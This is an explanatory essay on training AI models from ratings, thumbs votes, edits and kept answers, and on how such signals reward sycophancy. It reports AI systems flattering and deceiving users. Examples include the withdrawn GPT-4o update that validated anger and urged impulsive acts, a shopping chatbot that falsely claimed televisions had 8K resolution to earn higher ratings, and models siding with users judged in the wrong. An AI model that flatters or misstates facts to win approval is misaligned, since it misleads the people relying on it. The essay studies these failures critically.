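*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the chatbots that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators provide the main reward signal. Some read an existing conversation and judge the latest reply, while others chat with the character themselves and judge each reply as it arrives. When they compare two replies, they rank the more engaging one higher. These rankings may be careful, but they measure engagement, which a feed that counts clicks already rewards.

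Annotators also disagree a lot. In one experiment, Meta had three people judge each pair of replies and trained a reward model on one of the three verdicts, picked at random. The model predicted a single annotator's choice 60% of the time, and 71% of the time for pairs on which all three had agreed. Unanimous verdicts can still be wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who share working conditions may share the resulting biases, so checking whether they agree won't remove those biases. For example, raters rushing through the same long batch may all prefer whichever answer looks more confident.

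Models now do some of the rating. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a stronger "expert" model grades the assistant's answers, and the researchers retrain the reward model on new grades at fixed intervals, such as every few hundred training steps. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes Claude, developers often add training data generated from a written specification or constitution, but human feedback is still central.

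### How far does a rating resemble a click?

A rating is closer to Kuaishou's satisfaction questionnaire than to a click or a play in two respects. The rater has at least read the answer, whereas people click on an item before they have seen it. The rater also knows that someone wants an opinion.

Assistants do produce consumption signals. Meta trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, which is much like predicting whether someone will watch the next clip. It would be a mistake to treat this signal as the same kind of evidence as a considered comparison of two answers, even though both can be part of the same reward.

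Ratings resemble clicks most in their timing. The man with the angry message enjoys a supportive answer at once, while any benefit from waiting comes later. If he rates the answer straight away, he may favour the supportive one for the same reason a tired person favours the action film over the documentary.

This doesn't apply to a paid rater, who has no quarrel with the brother and nothing to gain from either answer. She can still be wrong, even if she is patient and conscientious, because she has to guess what the brother will do. Saves have a similar weakness, since the nurse hadn't seen the documentaries she queued. More time to think would make ratings less impulsive, but raters still wouldn't know how the advice turned out.

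Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that the guessing creates a further problem, because an assistant can earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic. They tested this with a language model that played shoppers who wanted products with particular features and rated a chatbot's service. The chatbot could see each product's details, but the shopper had to ask about them.

The researchers scored each purchase by its real value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the cheapest scored 1.

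Training a chatbot on ratings that simulated shoppers gave straight after the conversation steadily raised their satisfaction, but the real value to them fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three on offer did. Real value rose when the shoppers learned what they had bought before giving a rating.

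These shoppers depended entirely on the chatbot for information, whereas the man asking about his brother knows things about his family that the assistant doesn't. Advice about a brother is also harder to score than a claim that a television has 8K resolution. The experiment still shows how ratings can mislead even when no one acts on impulse.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

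OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The weights affect the outcome, as they do in a feed's ranking score. The update discussed in the paper added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

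The evidence that thumbs data caused the episode is incomplete, though it is often blamed. The update also changed memory and used fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The explanation doesn't report a test of the model with only the thumbs data removed. It also counts against blaming ratings in general, because the primary signal, whatever went into it, had apparently been keeping the problem under control.

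OpenAI's checks before the release had some of the same weakness as the thumbs signal. The company tried the update on a small number of users and got good results on their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. It later described that decision as the wrong call.

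The experts also judged the answers before seeing how anyone's life turned out. They had spent a lot of time with the models and knew how OpenAI wanted them to behave, so some of them noticed a change that didn't show up in the numbers. An immediate judgement can therefore be good if the judge can recognise the problem in the answer itself. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the week of the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

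### Experiments with flattering assistants

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often models flatter people and what effects flattery has. Given requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour, 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one set of 2,000 posts where Reddit users had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which newer models have since overtaken, so these rates may not describe current assistants.

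The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that did one or the other. The table compares the flattered participants' ratings with those of the others.

| Measure | First imagined dilemma study | Second imagined dilemma study | Real conflict |
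|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and rated their own likelihood of returning for similar advice about 13% higher. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who got disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got flattering ones. A developer who trained an assistant on the quality ratings would be training it to give replies that make users less likely to apologise.

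The study had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect that people disliked criticism rather than that they liked flattery. Each person also saw only one kind of reply, whereas a paid rater compares two and might notice that one is flattering.

It's also unclear how many of these people were misled. Reddit users had already judged the behaviour in the imagined dilemmas to be wrong, but nobody had heard the other side of the real conflicts, and some participants may have had good reason to feel more confident. The researchers found that approval rose as willingness to apologise fell, but they measured everything soon after the exchange, so they couldn't tell whether people later regretted the advice.

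### Conversations that people came to regret

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of regret in 1.5 million real Claude conversations. They used a language model to find exchanges that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or having acted against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

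To see how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers sampled over 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumb up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average for all three types. When the conversation contained signs that the user had been affected, the share was well below average for distorted actions and value judgements, but still above average for false beliefs.

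The examples of distorted action resemble the case of the man and his brother. In about 50 instances, people sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks that people approve first and regret later, because it is partly circular. Sharma and colleagues point out that the signs of distorted action often include expressions of regret, and people who have just complained about an answer will naturally rate it badly. The study also compares different conversations instead of following the same people over time. People who give a thumbs up or down are also unusual, since they tend to do so when an answer is especially good or bad.

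The result for false beliefs is less circular and more worrying for anyone who hopes to fix ratings by collecting them later. Some people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, ended relationships or lost money, and most of them still believed the theories. A later rating can correct an earlier one only if the person has found out that something went wrong.

### Do expert raters and written principles solve the problem?

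Developers already know that raw approval is unreliable, and some have limited how they use it. Meta found that its predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting broadly agreed with its annotators' preferences, but it judged those predictions unsuitable for training the chatbot directly. Users often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, then gave one after the final answer. They also tended to give one at the end of a chat, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. A chatbot trained on those ratings would learn to ask fewer questions and offer more pleasantries.

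Meta now uses these predictions only to help rank candidate replies, and the best candidates become training examples. User feedback still has some influence, but much less than if training kept adjusting the chatbot's replies to raise the predicted number of thumbs-up ratings.

Anthropic says that sycophancy has been declining across its model generations. Sharma and colleagues also ran a test that gives some support to the argument for better judges. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. Choosing from more answers did not change the share of disempowering ones much. If the reward model had favoured the kind of answers that users appear to favour in their thumbs ratings, we would expect the share to rise.

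But the reward model didn't steer away from those answers either, so this is evidence that the problem is smaller but not solved. The prompts were also artificial, and the model that classified the answers was inconsistent. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common in the ratings data between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say whether the cause was the models, the users or a change in who gives feedback.

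Professional raters can share users' tastes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites earlier research on existing preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Developers can also optimize a chatbot too heavily against a reward model, even one built from careful judgements. When Meta did this with one version of its chatbot, the reward model scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

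Written principles are most useful against faults that a judge can see in the answer. A model that follows a rule against flattery can mark down the answer that tells the man he is right without asking what happened, and it can do this for millions of answers, unaffected by fatigue or flattery. But to judge whether he should wait a day or a month before writing to his brother, the model would need to know how similar advice had worked out for other people, and neither the rule nor the conversation contains that information.

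## Could assistants learn from what people keep and return to?

What people do with an answer afterwards is some evidence of how it worked out. The man who asked about his brother might send the message as drafted, rewrite it, or leave it unsent for a month. A few things people do with answers resemble saving, and developers could record them along with ratings and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes.

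### What might count as a save

Keeping an answer or returning to it can show that someone plans to use it, that she has used it, or how she judges it once she knows how things turned out.

| Act | What it mainly records | When it means something else |
|---|---|---|
| Starring an answer | A plan to come back to it | She is showing approval, as with many GitHub stars |
| Exporting an answer to a file | A plan | She has to hand the file in, so it is a use |
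| Copying text | A use | She pastes it into her notes for later, so it is a plan |
| Keeping generated code for days | A use, and perhaps a later judgement | Nobody has run or reread the code |
| Reopening a document | A use | She has come back to correct it, so it is a later judgement |
| Setting a standing instruction or goal | A plan for her own future requests | She has forgotten that she set it |

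Starring an answer or setting an instruction suggests what a person aspires to, while keeping code or reopening a document is closer to evidence of follow-through. None of these acts is reliable evidence of a later judgement, because someone can keep a paragraph for a year without asking whether it is any good.

A standing instruction is like a podcast subscription. It covers answers that don't exist yet rather than any particular one, and it stays in force until someone cancels it.

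### A tutor at midnight

On Sunday, a student sets up an assistant as her statistics tutor. She tells it to give hints and never full solutions, because she wants to understand the material before her exam. At midnight on Wednesday, she is stuck on a problem due at nine the next morning, and she asks for the answer. The tutor could write out the solution or give her another hint.

If she rated both replies right away, she would probably prefer the solution. A reward model trained on many such ratings would learn that a tutor should give answers on request.

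An assistant that learned from the work the student keeps would favor solutions over hints, just as it would if it learned from her ratings, so kept work wouldn't correct the ratings. She would paste a solution into her problem sheet, submit it and leave the file on her laptop until the summer. A hint would leave her almost nothing to keep, and the service might see only that she spent another forty minutes on the question and then wrote something of her own.

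Her standing instruction supports giving the hint. But she wrote it on a Sunday with no deadline near, and she may not have meant it to apply when it would lose her marks on a problem sheet. The nurse made a similar mistake if she forgot about her shifts when she queued eight documentaries.

A later judgement would be more informative. The tutor could check a week later whether she can solve a similar problem without help, or ask her after the exam which reply she is glad she got. Even if she learned more from the hint, she might still think an hour's sleep was worth more to her that night.

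### Joining an answer to its later use

To learn from any of this, a developer needs a record that connects each reply with what became of it. Pinterest built one for pins by matching saves with return visits over the following week. For an assistant, the steps might be:

1. Give each reply an identifier, and store it with the prompt and any standing instructions in force at the time.
2. Fix a time window in advance, such as 14 days for coursework.
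3. Log what happens to the reply during the window, including copying, editing, reopening and deletion, and how much of the text survives.
4. When the window closes, turn those events into a score. If the service lost track of the reply, mark the score as unknown rather than low.
5. Train a reward model to predict the score from the prompt, the instructions and the reply.

The length of the window can determine which reply scores higher. The student's record favours the solution if the window closes at nine on Thursday morning, but it may favour the hint if the window runs until the exam. By then, though, many other things will have affected her mark, and the developer may have replaced the model.

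The record also lacks a comparison. Reward models usually learn from two answers to the same prompt, but the student received only one, so nobody knows what she would have done with a different one. A developer could randomly give solutions to some students and hints to others who ask similar questions, then compare the results. With enough students, this would show which kind of reply does better on average, though not which was better for her.

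### Learning from edits

No public study appears to have trained an assistant on answers that people starred, exported or reopened. Researchers have come closer by using people's edits, which show how far an answer was from what someone was willing to use.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) treats editing as a cost for the assistant to reduce. Its main measure adds up the cost over T rounds of writing:

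total cost = Δ(y₁, y₁′) + Δ(y₂, y₂′) + … + Δ(y_T, y_T′)

Here y is the assistant's draft in each round and y′ is the user's corrected version. Δ is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The researchers counted these edits in tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process. If someone deletes a 30-token paragraph from an email and swaps one two-token greeting for another, the edit distance is at most 32.

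GPT-4 played the users, whose hidden preferences depended on where each document came from. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to edit a draft, it always changed something, even if the draft already met the preference, so they had it first decide whether the draft needed edits.

Real people probably edit too little and leave a mediocre draft alone. Someone who gives up on an email and phones instead also makes no edits, and the formula would count her as perfectly satisfied. It also gives little weight to some very important changes, such as adding "not" to a sentence, which may count as only one token.

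For the student, reducing edits would be the wrong aim altogether. The reply that leaves her the least to change is the finished solution.

### Code that people accept and keep

Coding tools should have better records than most assistants, because the editor can log whether a developer accepts a suggestion and how much of it remains later. According to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), developers accept about 30% of the completions that JetBrains' cloud-based tool shows them. The rate for GitHub Copilot was 27.5% in 2022.

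Whether a developer accepts an AI code suggestion depends on the developer as well as the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that developers who had accepted a larger share of past suggestions were more likely to accept new ones. Accepted suggestions also took longer to appear than rejected ones, but this probably doesn't mean that developers prefer to wait.

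Beginners' acceptances may be especially hard to interpret. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites research by Prather and others on novices who slowly accept one suggestion after another, or who follow suggestions that don't match what they intended and get stuck in cycles of debugging. The student at midnight is in much the same position and might accept almost anything that looked like progress.

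Checking whether accepted code is kept should filter out some of these cases. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a Microsoft report, includes among its live-test measures the number of accepted characters still in place after a set time. If that time is only a few minutes, a developer may undo code accepted by mistake but won't discover a bug that appears only on certain days.

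Microsoft used this measure to evaluate its models, but trained them with rewards from a language model that passed or failed each suggestion. The research methods for code completion in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) derive rewards from existing reference code instead of survival, for example by measuring how closely a suggestion resembles that code. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users supply information a model can't detect, which would be a reason not to leave all the grading to models.

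There are also good reasons not to train directly on what developers do. When Microsoft stopped the editor from showing people suggestions they had already ignored, dismissals per user fell by 22.40%, even though the model had not changed. A model trained on the earlier dismissals would have learned partly from a fault in the editor.

Signals can also disagree. When Microsoft tested a newer model that also handled completion, along with changes to the editor, dismissals fell by 10.06%, but the estimated numbers of accepted and retained characters also fell. None of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so they may be noise. Still, a tool could plausibly annoy developers less while also writing less of the code they keep.

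### What people write next

A follow-up message can show that an answer failed, and sometimes why. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for this kind of feedback in the WildChat and LMSYS conversation collections. They tested whether training works better when it uses what the user wanted, such as clarification, and not only whether the feedback was positive or negative. The extra detail improved results on a set of short questions but not on a set of longer, more complex ones.

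*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also trains models on follow-ups. In one of its examples, a user asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then asks for 27 × 4. The model learns almost nothing about the email from the second request, which is sensible because the requests are unrelated. But the user may have copied the email and sent it to the whole team, and the model can't learn from that.

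People who are content with an answer often have no reason to write more. The student would probably just thank the tutor for the solution, if she wrote anything at all.

### Rating with hindsight

Seeing how each answer turns out would take weeks, so Liang and colleagues simulate the result. After the user acts on the assistant's advice, a language model predicts what happens next, and the rater sees this prediction before giving a rating.

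The simulator can work without seeing what the assistant told the user, so the assistant can't earn a better rating by making the outcome sound better than it is, as it can when people rate it straight away. The simulator may still get things wrong.

Liang and colleagues also tested the idea on 200 real people. Each person wanted a product that met a certain requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about the options. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given with hindsight. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

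| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either one. Returns differed clearly between the two. The choice to keep or return a product is also the closest thing in this research to a save made after people know what they got, and it was consistent with the real value of their decisions.

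The purchases were imaginary, though, and the researchers supplied the requirements. Participants also learned a simple fact from a product table. To rate the tutor with hindsight, a simulator would have to predict, without such a table, how much this student would learn from a hint at midnight. If it assumed that struggling is good for students, its ratings would reflect that assumption. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need adapting for situations that unfold in many stages.

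The benefits of training with hindsight extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate shopping ratings raised this to 0.700, and training with hindsight lowered it to 0.667. The changes are small, but neither kind of training targeted sycophancy.

### Why kept answers can mislead

People often keep text because keeping it is convenient. An adequate paragraph can stay in a company's report for years because nobody wants to rewrite it. Code can survive for the same reason, or because other code depends on it. If removing the code gets harder with time, a long window makes this problem worse.

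People also leave most good answers unsaved. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 7,000 are good, and people save 2% of the good ones and 0.5% of the others (all invented numbers). Of the 155 saved answers, 140 are good. But if the developer treats every unsaved answer as bad, it mislabels 6,860 good answers.

People save some kinds of good answers more often than others. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce needs the answer for about ten seconds, while someone who asks for a packing list will want it next week. If a reward model trained on saves ignored this difference, it would score packing lists above correct conversions. Developers can reduce the problem by comparing save rates only among answers to the same question.

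An assistant trained on what people keep could learn to write answers that look worth keeping, even if they don't get used. If a student asks how to revise for an exam, it might produce a colour-coded twelve-week timetable that the student exports and never opens again, when doing one past paper that night might have been better. Social media creators have to work out for themselves that checklists attract saves, but training would push an assistant towards such formats automatically. Developers could watch for this problem by checking whether people reopen a smaller share of what they export as exports rise.

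Long tracking also reduces privacy. To find out what happened to a copied paragraph, a service would have to monitor people's documents for days, including documents they share with colleagues who never agreed to it. Editing software on the user's own computer could instead calculate how much of the text remained and send the developer only that number, but the developer would then know less about why the text was kept.

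More intrusive data can be useful. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded 59 paid workers' mouse movements and used webcams to track where they looked while reading answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these data to a reward model raised its accuracy in predicting people's preferences from 55% to 64%, which nearly triples its advantage over guessing if guessing would be right half the time. Mouse and eye movements are consumption signals, so this result supports learning from behaviour in general rather than from saves in particular. Many people would also prefer starring an answer to being watched while they read it.

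### Should the assistant infer or ask?

The student's tutor could avoid much of this by going back to what she told it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI also wants models to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations the instructions don't cover.

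*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage closely related to reflective preferences. In it, OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will conclude as the user's decision.

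The Spec also limits what a model should conclude from past behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank, and that a one-off request shouldn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask a model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it. Under that rule, past thumbs-ups for flattery, like those that may have contributed to the GPT-4o episode, wouldn't count as a request for more.

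The tutor's problem is harder because both of the student's wishes are explicit instructions. People can normally replace an old instruction with a new one, but she gave the old one to restrain herself later. If the tutor obeys the new instruction at midnight, the rule fails in the situation she made it for, but if it refuses, it is holding her to a rule that she alone made and now wants to drop.

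Mowshowitz reads the Spec to mean that GPT should check with users when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection. The tutor could remind her of the rule, mention that the sheet is due at nine, and ask whether she wants to drop the rule for tonight. If she said yes, it would give her the solution and go back to hints on Thursday. That seems reasonable, but if she learns to type "yes" without reading the question, asking is little better than obeying at once. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

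It would help if the tutor had asked her on Sunday, when she set the rule, what it should do if she begged for an answer just before a deadline. She might have told it to offer one more hint before giving in, or to give her the solution along with a similar problem for the weekend. Then, when she asked for the answer at midnight, the tutor could follow a plan she had already thought about.

Instructions can also become outdated. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI tool to collect only peer-reviewed research. Much of the most useful work in the field then began to appear as preprints and company papers, which the tool left out for months. The only symptom was missing papers, so Illingworth didn't notice until colleagues kept emailing ones the tool should have found. Records of which of the tool's papers Illingworth kept would not have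 exposed the problem either, because the tool collected only papers that met the rule.

Asking people questions can tire them, and they may describe the student they would like to be, much as Netflix members overstated their interest in documentaries. Inference at least doesn't interrupt anyone, and the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues suggests that a system can learn something about people's ideals from how they respond to other things.

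Still, when an inferred aspiration conflicts with an instruction, the assistant has a good reason to follow the instruction. The student can read her rule, see that it is out of date and change it, but she can't easily dispute a score that a reward model has calculated from her old problem sheets.

What she keeps and returns to could instead help the tutor decide when to ask. If she has dropped the rule five Wednesdays in a row and never reopened the solutions, the tutor could ask her on Sunday afternoon whether she still wants it.
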